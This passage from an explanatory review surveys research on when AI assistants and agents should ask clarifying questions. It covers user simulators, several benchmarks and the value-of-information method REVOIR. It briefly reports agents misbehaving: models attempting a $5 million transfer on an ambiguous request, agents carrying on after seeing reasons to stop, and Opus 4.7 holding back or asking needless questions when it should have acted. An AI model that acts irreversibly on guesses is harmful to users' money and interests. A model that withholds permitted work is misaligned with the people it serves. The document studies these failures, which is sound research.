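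The differences for individual assistants are larger but happen to cancel out in the average. GPT-5.4 was right 50.0% of the time with people but 36.5% with simulated shoppers. The pooled figures imply that Qwen3.5-9B was right about 29% of the time with people and about 42% with simulated shoppers. GPT-5.4 was therefore the best of the three assistants with people and the worst with simulated shoppers. With so few participants, the standard errors are about 11 points for people and 6 for simulated shoppers, so both this reversal and the agreement in the averages could be due to chance.

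A larger comparison suggests that most simulated users make an assistant's job too easy. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an assistant handles requests from airline passengers and online shoppers. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The assistant, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one.

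People gave the assistant less information than GPT-4o did when it played the customer. When asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and were polite in 15%, compared with 49%. When the assistant opened the wrong booking, the human customer repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else to do.

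Simulated users also rate the assistant more favorably than people do. GPT-5.1's ratings were much higher for human-likeness and also higher for willingness to use the assistant again. The benchmark's automatic check, which compares the final database with the expected one, also differed from people's judgments. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures.

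More realistic instructions don't easily fix this. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after mistakes. It became less polite, as intended, but it now expressed uncertainty in 13% of its messages, compared with 6% for people. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. Four models trained to imitate users or people didn't close the gap either.

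The choice of simulator can also change a result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as the assistant on τ-bench's shopping tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often GPT-4o had completed each task in five runs with a simulated customer.

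They report that simulated users make hard tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy. On tasks that GPT-4o had never completed with a simulated customer, it succeeded with Americans 30.8% of the time. On tasks it had completed in three runs out of five, it succeeded with Americans 39.0% of the time. Grouping tasks by the results of only five runs exaggerates this pattern. When GPT-4o fails a task in all five runs, that is partly bad luck, and it would probably do better in another five with the same simulated customer. The overall averages are less open to this problem. The simulated average is 50% by design, because the six levels of simulated success run evenly from 0% to 100%. The average with Americans was not far below that, at 45.2%.

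That American average combines two different results. The success rate was 50.6% with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. Differences between the countries were small and not statistically significant. Tests with a simulated user can therefore match the results for one group well and still fail to show the problems another group has.

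Both studies asked people to act out tasks that weren't their own, which may have made people seem harder to help than they are. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and blamed the user in 62% of them, compared with 40% for simulated users. Some participants misunderstood the written task or only partly followed it, a mistake that a shopper returning their own air purifier couldn't make.

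### Which results hold up

The exact success rates are the least reliable part of Dai and colleagues' study. When the researchers stopped the simulated shopper's wishes from evolving during the conversation, all three assistants scored higher, and GPT-5.4's score rose from about 1.0 to 1.22. The researchers acknowledge that their numbers depend on the simulator's design. They also couldn't check the vaguest requests against people, since their participants already had a product in mind. The customer service results don't show whether the scores are too high or too low, because those simulators volunteered too much, while this shopper had instructions to volunteer nothing. A real parent might well mention the excavators without being asked.

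The claim that each model commits at its own fixed moment is also doubtful. In the human study, GPT-5.4 always ranked the dog treats first and scored 1.477, which by the formula means it committed after about one turn. In the check against real shoppers, it took 11.9 turns with people and 10.2 with simulated users, who also began with concrete requests. Some difference between the conditions must strongly affect when GPT-5.4 stops asking.

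Comparisons that change one thing and keep the simulated user the same are more trustworthy. In one such comparison, the replay, models ranked the same candidates from two sets of conversations with the same simulated shopper, and they did about twice as well with the conversations people had conducted. The replay needs repeating with more than five products, but it doesn't depend on the shopper being realistic in every respect. Laban and colleagues' comparison of one message with several is stronger still, because it covers six kinds of task and assumes only that users leave something for later, as real users often do. Its 39% figure comes from 2025 models and a simulated user who reveals one piece of the request at a time.

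The benefits of training are harder to judge, because Qwen3.5-9B was trained and tested with the same kind of simulated shopper. It may have learned to draw out what users want, or only what this simulated shopper responds to. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing assistants broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the conclusions hold. For the trained Qwen model, that would mean testing it with real shoppers who haven't yet decided what to buy.

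## Agents on long tasks with missing instructions

In the shopping study, a wrong guess did no damage because the assistant never bought anything. An agent, meaning an assistant that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, acts on its guesses. Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a work trip. It books a flight, picks a hotel near the meeting and opens the company's expense form, which requires one of two project codes. The user didn't mention a code, may not have known the form needed one, and may now be busy with something else.

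Mistakes also accumulate. If the trip involves four such choices and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time, it gets all four right only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. An early mistake can also make later work useless, such as a hotel booking made to fit the wrong flight. A user can correct a chatbot's wrong answer in the next message, but can't take back an email that an agent has already sent.

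### Removing details from complete tasks

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, released *LHAW* in February 2026 to measure how agents cope when a long task lacks a detail they need. Its tasks come from three benchmarks: TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated software company), SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software) and MCP-Atlas (tasks that need a range of external tools). The team kept only tasks that current models could complete or, for the office work, get at least halfway through. If an agent then fails a task with a detail removed, the cause is more likely to be the missing detail than a lack of skill.

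A language model splits each set of instructions into separate pieces of information. A piece may concern the goal, a constraint, an input such as a file, or the context, such as which team should receive a report. The model scores each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 for how critical it is and for how easily an agent could guess it, and combines the scores:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

A critical file name that appears nowhere else has a priority of 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. A critical file format that an agent might infer from other files in the folder has a priority of 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The team deleted one or two pieces per task. They also tried replacing pieces with vague words such as "the file", and found that this can be harder for agents than deletion. An agent may notice that a piece is missing, but a vague phrase can lead it to make a wrong assumption with confidence.

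The scores only predict whether a detail matters. To check these predictions, the team had agents attempt each shortened task several times and compared which checkpoints each run had passed by the end. The table shows the three classes and the number of variants in each.

| Class | Result of the trial runs | Office | Software | Tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every run fails | 40 | 31 | 50 | 121 |
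| Divergent | Some runs succeed, and the runs end differently | 30 | 34 | 30 | 94 |
| Benign | Every run succeeds | 15 | 35 | 20 | 70 |

The team chose this mix, so it doesn't show how often missing details matter in practice. The classes also depend on the agents in the trials, because a better agent might find a missing file name by searching the folders.

The team discarded a fourth class, in which the shortened instructions describe a different but valid task. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", every run can return the same complete list, which the user didn't want. This is semantic collapse in an agent that acts. It is probably the hardest kind of error for a user to notice, so the benchmark leaves out some of the most worrying cases.

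### How much success asking restores

The agents attempted each variant three times without help and three times with a tool for asking a simulated user questions. This user supplied the deleted details when asked about them and told the agent to use its own judgement on anything else. For three of the five models, the table gives the share of tasks completed in at least one of three runs.

| | Full instructions | Details missing | Details missing, could ask | Runs in which it asked |
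|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42.0% | 74.0% | 97% |
| Tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39.0% | 71.0% | 73% |
| Tools, Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44.0% | 65.0% | 50% |
| Office, GPT-5.2 | 61.5% | 33.8% | 40.3% | 87% |
| Office, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8% | 29.4% | 35.3% | 79% |
| Office, Gemini 3 Flash | 69.2% | 31.8% | 36.0% | 32% |
| Software, GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 69.0% | 91.0% | 81% |
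| Software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.0% | 79.0% | 79.0% | 11% |
| Software, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.7% | 73.0% | 72.0% | 0% |

On the tool tasks, GPT-5.2 lost 58 points when details were missing and regained 32 of them (55%) by asking questions. Sonnet 4.5 regained 67% of its loss and Gemini 3 Flash regained 43%. On the software tasks, GPT-5.2 was the only model that asked regularly and the only one that gained.

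The remaining gap on the tool tasks is partly due to how the team selected them. GPT-5.2 starts at 100% because the team kept only tasks that it and two other models had completed at least once in three tries. On a fresh attempt, it would probably miss a few even with full instructions.

Asking more questions didn't always bring more success. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points on the tool tasks, but Sonnet gained more than twice as much per question. The team also varied what it told Sonnet about the user's time. In 300 runs, Sonnet asked 186 questions by default, and its average share of checkpoints passed rose by 23.3 points. It asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points when told that the user was sitting with it, and asked 124 and gained 16.7 points when told that the user was a busy executive. Asking 80 more questions than the default for the attentive user added 2.3 points,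 while asking 62 fewer for the executive reduced the gain by 6.6.

### Telling complete issues from incomplete ones

An agent that asks questions on every task would do well on LHAW's outcome-critical variants but annoy users whose tasks don't need clarification. *AMBIG-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents can tell when clarification is needed. GPT-4o wrote vague summaries of 500 software fault reports whose descriptions human reviewers had judged sufficient. Agents received either the full report or the summary and could ask a simulated user questions.

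With a neutral prompt that merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions on 56% of the summaries and 8% of the full reports. When the prompt stressed that questions were critical to success, the figures were 82% and 3%. No other model did as well. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions under any prompt. When Llama 3.1 was told to check that it had everything it needed, it asked questions on 91% of the summaries and 95% of the full reports, so its questions didn't indicate whether anything was missing.

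When the researchers required the models to ask questions, every model solved more of the summarised issues. Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many as it did with the full reports, and Llama 3.1 solved 54% as many. These models are now old, and the summaries left out more than most naturally vague reports do, so the gaps should have been easier to spot.

The detection test also counted only questions in an agent's first three turns, so an agent that spent those turns exploring the code and asked later would count as having missed the gap. Yet Vijayvargiya and colleagues praise the Claude Sonnet models for exploring before they ask.

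### Gaps that appear during the work

Many gaps in an agent's instructions are not visible at the start of a task. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, has 300 tasks built around such gaps, half software repairs and half SQL database queries. Each task has three to five "blockers", which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory pieces of information that prevent a correct result. One database task is to count the "quick pit stops" in motor racing, with no definition of "quick".

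To check that agents had to explore to find the blockers, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the SQL tasks without database access. Its questions covered 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore the databases. Contradictions were the least affected because the conflicting statements often appear in the request itself.

The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed in at least one of three runs, both when they were given all the information and when they had a tool for asking questions. Ask-F1, explained below, is a score for their questions.

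| | SQL, full information | SQL, could ask | SQL, Ask-F1 | Software, full information | Software, could ask | Software, Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

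The fall is much steeper than in LHAW because an agent must resolve every blocker to complete a task. An agent with an independent 61% chance of finding each of four blockers would find all four in 14% of runs.

### Lucky guesses and the Ask-F1 score

Most benchmarks check only the final result, so an agent that guesses a missing value correctly scores the same as one that asked. If two values look equally plausible, a guess succeeds half the time. When a benchmark counts the best of three runs, as LHAW and HiL-Bench both do, guessing succeeds 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the time, though a real user usually gets only one run. HiL-Bench limits this problem by using blockers with too many possible answers to guess and keeping only tasks that agents almost never complete without asking.

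Ask-F1 scores the questions themselves. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that concern a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that its questions resolve:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent asks three questions, two of which resolve one blocker each. Its precision is 2/3, its recall is 2/5, and its Ask-F1 is 50%. Elfeki and colleagues give the example of an agent that resolves four of five blockers after asking 50 questions. Its precision is 8%, its recall is 80%, and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. Ask-F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything.

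Neither of these agents would complete the task, though the second came closer. Ask-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, no matter how serious a mistake or how disruptive an interruption would be. In software, Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 but completed the most tasks, although all the completion rates were low. A sensible question also counts as irrelevant if it isn't about a listed blocker.

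The researchers then trained Qwen3-32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a new blocker, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of blockers found. Ignoring the final reward, a question with probability p of finding a new blocker raises the expected reward if 0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) > 0, or p > 25%. On 30 held-out SQL tasks, Ask-F1 rose from 18% to 46%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 11% to 24%. Training on one kind of task also helped somewhat with the other, which suggests that the model learned more than which questions to ask about databases.

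### Safe results that were luck

When an agent guesses at a missing instruction, a wrong guess matters more if its action can't be undone. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should act in one version of each pair. The other version has a single change, such as a missing detail or a failed tool, that should make the agent refuse or ask. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that ignores the task's content and abstains with probability p would succeed on p × (1 − p) of the pairs, which is at most 25%.

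The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly, and Claude Opus 4.7 handled 59.4%. On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back. They were no more careful when the task involved changing something than when it only required a report.

Several case studies involve verbs with two meanings. "Finalize" could mean saving a document or sending it, and "reconcile" could mean reporting a discrepancy or placing an order to fix it. Opus 4.7 saved the document, and GPT-4o only reported the discrepancy. Both results were safe, but neither model mentioned the other meaning, so there is no evidence that either had noticed the risk. Liu and colleagues call this "safety-by-luck". In another case, three models tried to send \$5 million from a personal account, and the transfers failed only because the account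 held less than \$5,000.

Opus 4.7 also made the opposite mistake. In one task it had a complete order number but asked for the customer's account number, which it didn't need. In another, the user asked it to "clear each one up", referring to three items. It cleared a usage history without asking what "clear" meant, then asked about the other two items only because it couldn't find them. The researchers picked these cases by hand to illustrate kinds of failure, so the cases don't show how often each kind occurs.

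Telling agents to be careful helps some models and hurts others. A strict instruction to verify the request and never guess raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on the pairs from 40.1% to 62.9%. The same instruction lowered Opus 4.7's score from 59.1% to 51.2%, because the model held back on 40.7% of the tasks where it should have acted, up from 18.8%.

### Wrong turns early in a search

Search agents rarely do anything irreversible, but they show how an early guess affects later steps. Suppose a user asks where the director of a film's remake went to school, and the film has two remakes. An agent that picks the wrong remake can correctly find its director and the director's school and still give the wrong answer.

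Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, built 211 multi-step questions of this kind, mostly in Chinese, with 463 ambiguous or factually wrong details spread across the steps. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 40.8% correctly, compared with 81.0% when the questions were unambiguous.

Tao and colleagues found that agents that searched and then asked the simulated user got the ambiguous steps right 93.4% of the time on average. Those that guessed without much searching were right 56.5% of the time, and those that searched heavily and then guessed were right 51.9% of the time. The researchers infer that the heavy searchers had often seen several candidates and were unsure which was right, but failed to ask.

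The figure for asking is high partly because the simulated user supplies a clue written to separate the right candidate from the others. The small difference between the two kinds of guessing is weak evidence that searching does harm, because agents may search longer at harder steps, which they would be more likely to get wrong anyway.

Reminding agents that questions might be ambiguous made them much better at noticing the ambiguity, but their average share of correct final answers rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. With the reminder, Opus 4.7 asked clarifying questions nearly twice as often, but its share of correct answers fell slightly, from 39.8% to 38.9%.

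### Too few questions, or the wrong ones

These studies' findings differ on what agents get wrong. Tao and colleagues mostly found that agents asked too few questions, and Elfeki and colleagues found the same for the GPT models. But in LHAW, GPT-5.2 asked questions in most runs, and a language model used as a judge rated some of them unnecessary in 38% of the tool-task runs where GPT-5.2 asked any.

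Task design may explain much of this. LHAW deletes details from the instructions, so an agent can notice the gap before it starts. HiL-Bench has several gaps per task, most of which appear after work has begun. An agent that asks one or two questions at the outset and then works without stopping would seem to ask too many questions in LHAW and too few in HiL-Bench. The tests also used different models, GPT-5.2 in LHAW and GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 in HiL-Bench. Running the same model on both would show how much the design matters.

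The evidence on timing is also mixed. LHAW's judge found a timing or strategy problem in at most 4% of the runs in which each model asked questions, but it couldn't count questions that an agent never asked. Liu and colleagues studied tasks where the reason to stop appears only during the work. In 74% of the failures, the agent had already seen that reason in a tool's output and carried on, while in 3% it acted too early to have seen it. Responding to what they had already read would have helped these agents more than waiting longer before acting.

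Asking users questions can also make agents perform worse. In *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced faults into users' requests and gave the simulated users temperaments ranging from precise to evasive. They report that conversation helped agents working in operating systems and databases, which agents can inspect directly, but hurt agents working through outside services whose workings they couldn't see. They attribute the harm to too much text in the agent's context. If that is right, the benefit of a question depends partly on whether the agent can check the answer against its surroundings.

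## Deciding whether to ask, act or list the readings

A question is worth asking if the answer would improve the result enough to justify the interruption. Most of the agents in the previous section made this judgement implicitly, as part of writing their next message. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that calculates it. The assistant, REVOIR (rational enquiry via value-of-information reasoning), estimates how good the result would be if it acted now and if it asked first, subtracts the burden on the user, and takes the better option. One of its designers, Tan Zhi-Xuan, also worked on CLIPS, the helper in a simulated room that could not ask questions.

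### The conversational assistance game

REVOIR treats a conversation as an assistance game, like the one in which CLIPS operated, with the user and the assistant as the two players. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the framework in 2016. The conversational version has six parts:

- the states, each made up of the outside world (a kitchen, say, or a folder of code) and the conversation so far
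- the actions open to each player, who can send messages or change the world
- the rules for how each action changes the state
- the possible intents, written in ordinary language
- the reward, which is the same for both players
- the starting probabilities of the intents and of the state of the world

The user opens with a request, and the players then take turns. The reward is

reward = value of the final result for this intent − costs along the way

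The drawbacks for the user are reading questions, writing answers and receiving the wrong result. A result can be partly useful, so the assistant can do well without identifying the intent exactly. For example, a flight on the right day but an hour too late is still worth something.

The game also specifies who can end the conversation. In one version, the assistant's first answer is final. In the other, the user can accept the answer or correct it, and the assistant tries again after a correction. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that earlier work on clarifying questions generally assumed the first version.

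### How REVOIR chooses

Finding the best possible policy would mean planning through every conversation that could follow, so REVOIR looks only one exchange ahead. A language model carries out each step:

1. It writes five different readings of the request. On later turns it can keep or drop earlier ones.
2. It scores each reading from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and rescales the scores to add up to 1. These weights are the assistant's belief.
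3. It drafts a response and scores it against each reading. The average of these scores, weighted by the belief, is the value of acting.
4. It drafts five questions. For each question, it plays a user with each of the readings in turn and answers. It then updates the belief, drafts a new response and estimates how good that response would be.
5. It asks the best question if the value of asking is higher than the value of acting. Otherwise it acts.

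When a real answer arrives, the process starts again. The two values are

value of acting = Σ P(reading) × value of the response under that reading − cost of responding

value of asking = Σ P(answer) × value of acting after that answer − cost of the question and the answer

If the user can correct mistakes, the value of acting also includes what the assistant could achieve after a correction. (In these formulas, the designers use "value of information" for the whole expected reward after an answer. The improvement over acting immediately, which is the meaning given earlier, is the difference between the two.)

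### An example with two reports

Suppose a user asks for a summary of "the report", and the folder contains a quarterly report and an annual one. The assistant assigns a 70% probability to the quarterly report and 30% to the annual one. The right summary has a value of 1 and the wrong one has a value of 0. Asking which report the user means subtracts 0.2, because the user has to stop and reply.

acting: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

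asking: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

The answer would improve the expected result by 0.3 and costs 0.2, so the assistant should ask. Now suppose the user can correct a wrong summary at a cost of 0.1:

acting: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.97

Asking is still worth 0.8, so the assistant should write the quarterly summary and see whether the user complains. The user gets the right summary either way and has to step in only 30% of the time. Asking would now be better only if the question reduced the value by less than 0.03.

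This assumes that the user always notices the mistake. If they notice it a fraction n of the time, acting is worth 0.7 + 0.27n, and asking is better when n is below about 37%. Most people would notice that a summary was of the wrong report, but they might miss a wrong assumption in a spreadsheet formula.

The assistant needs to be surer before acting when a mistake would do harm. If it will email the summary straight to a client, sending the wrong one might be worth −1. Acting when 70% sure is then worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The assistant would need to be more than 90% sure for acting to beat asking, up from 80% when a wrong summary was worth 0.

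### Why lower entropy is the wrong target

Many methods choose the question expected to reduce entropy most, and keep asking until entropy falls below a threshold or the questions run out. Zhang and Choi's simulated-user method, described in the first section, also uses entropy to measure doubt. But a question can remove a lot of doubt without improving the result.

An assistant that asks whichever question removes the most entropy can ask a useless question before a useful one. Suppose an assistant booking a flight to London is 90% sure that the user means the English city, and thinks the trip is equally likely to be for work or pleasure. Asking about the purpose would remove 1 bit of entropy and asking about the city only 0.47 bits, so the assistant would ask about the purpose first. But if the same flight is best for both purposes, the answer wouldn't change the booking, whereas asking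 about the city would raise the chance of booking the right one from 90% to 100%.

The general argument depends on a property of Bayes' rule. Some answers will raise the probability of a reading and others will lower it, but on average the belief after hearing an answer equals the belief before. If the assistant would take the same action whatever it heard, the expected result therefore stays the same. A question has value only if at least one possible answer would lead to a different action. For an assistant that always chooses the best of a fixed set of actions,

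average over answers of (best value after the answer) ≥ best value now

Before costs, then, such an assistant can't expect to lose by asking.

Asking questions to reduce entropy is a special case of REVOIR that replaces the value of the result with the logarithm of the probability the assistant gives to the true reading. REVOIR's designers also built this version, called REIGN, to compare the two objectives with everything else unchanged.

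### Results on ambiguous questions

The first experiment used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions drawn from the AmbigQA data, with 200 held back for testing. GPT-4o-mini simulated a user with one reading in mind. It also scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The assistant could ask up to ten questions. In the version that allowed corrections, the user could make up to five.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. ReAct is a common prompting method that alternates written reasoning with actions. The entropy threshold method uses the same kind of belief as REVOIR, but has the assistant ask questions until the belief is concentrated enough.

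| | Questions, first answer final | Score | Questions plus corrections, user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REIGN | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 3.3 | 0.451 | 5.0 | 0.493 |
| Answers at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Shown the right answer | 0 | 0.619 | 0 | 0.619 |

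The possible gain was small, since a model that had seen the right answer and rephrased it scored only 0.12 more than one that answered at once. REVOIR and ReAct scored about the same, but REVOIR asked half as many questions. With two stronger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR scored higher than every version of ReAct, which asked very few questions with these models. With GPT-5.4-mini, REIGN and the entropy threshold scored close to REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

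When users could correct mistakes, REVOIR's questions fell from 1.9 to 1.0 per conversation, as we would expect from the two-report example. ReAct's rose from 3.8 to 4.5, although there was less reason to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that REVOIR also needed fewer exchanges in total, but their figures support this only where they allowed longer messages. The total fell from 5.6 to 3.9 with the loosest limits on message length, but rose slightly with the tightest limits, which are the ones shown in the table.

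The researchers also ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Scores improved slightly and unevenly, and above the "low" setting the model asked almost no questions. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. The researchers infer that the models use the extra reasoning to improve the answer rather than to consider whether to ask. The models in the shopping study ran with little or no reasoning, and this result makes it less likely that more reasoning would have led them to ask more.

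Asking less isn't always a fault, though. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped asking when corrections were available, as a rational assistant would if corrections were easy enough.

### Results in a simulated kitchen

The second experiment used ADAPT, a text simulation of a household with over 230 objects. The agent has to complete a task, such as making an omelette for breakfast, for a user with unstated preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. The score is the share of the relevant preferences that the finished meal satisfies. All methods used Llama-3.1-70B, and the figures for the other methods come from ADAPT's designers.

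The fine-tuned agent had been trained on the preferences of some test users but not others. The prompt for one version of REVOIR included the first group's preferences as examples.

| | Familiar users | Questions | New users | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, with examples | 58.8% | 2.1 | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 2.0 | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 22.2 | 50.8% | 22.4 |
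| Fine-tuned to ask | 44.1% | 9.8 | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 2.3 | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Never asks | 27.5% | 0 | 28.6% | 0 |
| Told the preferences | 65.5% | 0 | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied a share of preferences 13 to 15 percentage points higher than the fine-tuned agent did, and asked about a fifth as many questions. The result for new users is fairer because the prompt already contained the familiar users' preferences. Even without examples, asking two well-chosen questions worked about as well as asking 22 routine ones.

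The rule for deciding when to ask doesn't fully explain REVOIR's results in the table. Those results come from a version that kept a separate probability for each preference, such as 60% for non-dairy milk. Another version weighed complete sets of preferences against each other. Without examples, that version satisfied only 33% to 36% of the preferences, no better than ReAct, although it used the same rule and asked about as many questions. It had only six sets to choose from, so the right combination may rarely have been among them. Nobody tested separate probabilities with a simpler rule for asking, so the experiment doesn't show how much the value-of-information calculation adds.

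### Costs and assumptions

REVOIR needs no training, but each decision takes a lot of computation. With five questions and five readings, it simulates 25 replies. On the ambiguous questions, Llama-3.1-8B processed between 10,600 and 21,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) with REVOIR and 2,600 with ReAct. Running ReAct 20 times and taking a majority vote used 73,900 tokens and scored 0.564 when the first answer was final, slightly above REVOIR's best score of 0.553.

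The experiments also modelled the user's time simply. In the first, a message had no penalty until it passed a word limit, usually 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user. The penalty then rose steadily, reaching 1 at twice the limit. This accounts for the user's reading and typing, but not for the interruption itself. In the kitchen experiment, the penalty for each question was almost zero (0.0005).

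Looking one exchange ahead fails when several answers are useful only together. Suppose a form needs four codes, the assistant has a 50% chance of guessing each one, and the form is worth 1 if all four are right and nothing otherwise. Guessing them all is worth 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. Asking for one code would raise that to 0.125. If each question carries a penalty of 0.1, the gain is too small to justify asking, so REVOIR would guess. Asking for all four codes would be worth 0.6, even after the four penalties. The HiL-Bench tasks in the previous section are much like this. They pose a further problem because most of their gaps appear only during the work, and REVOIR in its current form can't freely mix questions with actions. In the kitchen, it asked all its questions before it started.

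The estimates also depend on how accurately the assistant models the user. The same language model generates the readings and simulates the user's replies. If all five readings share a false assumption, no simulated user will contradict it, and the calculation will assign no value to asking about it. ClarifyGPT had the same weakness, because its questions could cover only differences between the programs it had sampled.

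Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested one kind of error in the user model. They made the simulated user dismiss a fifth of the questions with replies like "Just go with your best guess", which REVOIR's internal model didn't account for. REVOIR kept its advantage, and the scores of REVOIR and REIGN held up even when the user dismissed most questions, while ReAct's fell. A user who gives a confident but mistaken answer would be a harder test, since the assistant would update its belief in the wrong direction.

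Nine people also read logged conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. Their verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases. But they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, and six of those 10 conflicted with the intended reading. Real users may therefore miss mistakes that the simulated user corrects, which makes acting first riskier than REVOIR assumes.

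### Listing the readings with their answers

When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered immediately with more than minimal reasoning, it scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions, because its answers covered many readings. For example, it answered "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" with the actors from five versions of the story, made between 1947 and 1994. The scoring didn't penalize length or readings the user didn't have in mind.

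Listing fits into the value-of-information calculation as one more way to act. In the example of the two reports, suppose a message summarizing both is worth only 0.9 because the user has to read more, whichever report they meant. That is still higher than 0.8 for asking and 0.7 for guessing. The advantage disappears when the list gets long, or when the assistant has to do something that it can do only once.

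In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a model to give such lists, with up to five items that each pair a reading with its answer. If a user asks a film database to "show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the model writes one query in which the budget applies to both genres and another in which it applies only to thrillers.

The training data needed only the valid answers to each question, with no written readings. A procedure matched each answer the model gave to at most one valid answer, and the reward then depended on whether the question was ambiguous:

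ambiguous question: matched answers / valid answers (recall)

clear question: matched answers / answers given (precision)

A model that finds two of three valid answers to an ambiguous question scores 2/3, and one that adds a needless alternative to a clear question scores 1/2. For conversational questions, where wording varies, a match could also get partial credit based on shared words.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on two kinds of task. Ambrosia contains database requests like the one about films, and Abg-CoQA contains questions about a passage, asked partway through a conversation. They also tested the database model on AmbiQT, a dataset it hadn't trained on. The table shows how often each model found every valid answer to an ambiguous question.

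| | Ambrosia | AmbiQT | Abg-CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted to list readings | 3.8% | 9.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted to list readings | 18.3% | 38.2% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on example answers | 58.8% | 9.1% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained by reinforcement | 74.1% | 49.1% | 61.0% |

Training on examples worked on familiar databases but didn't carry over to new ones, while reinforcement learning carried over fairly well. Human judges found that about 90% of the listed readings explained the answers given with them. A clearly stated reading is useful even when its answer is wrong, because the user can see at once that it isn't what they meant.

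The reinforcement-trained model had trouble with clear questions. On Abg-CoQA, it included the right answer to 90.9% of them, but its precision was only 40.7%, the same as before training. Those figures are consistent with it typically giving about two answers to a question that had one. The reward probably encouraged this, since it did not penalize extra answers to ambiguous questions. The training mix may have contributed too, because only about 11% of the original examples were ambiguous, and the researchers repeated those until they outnumbered clear ones three to one.

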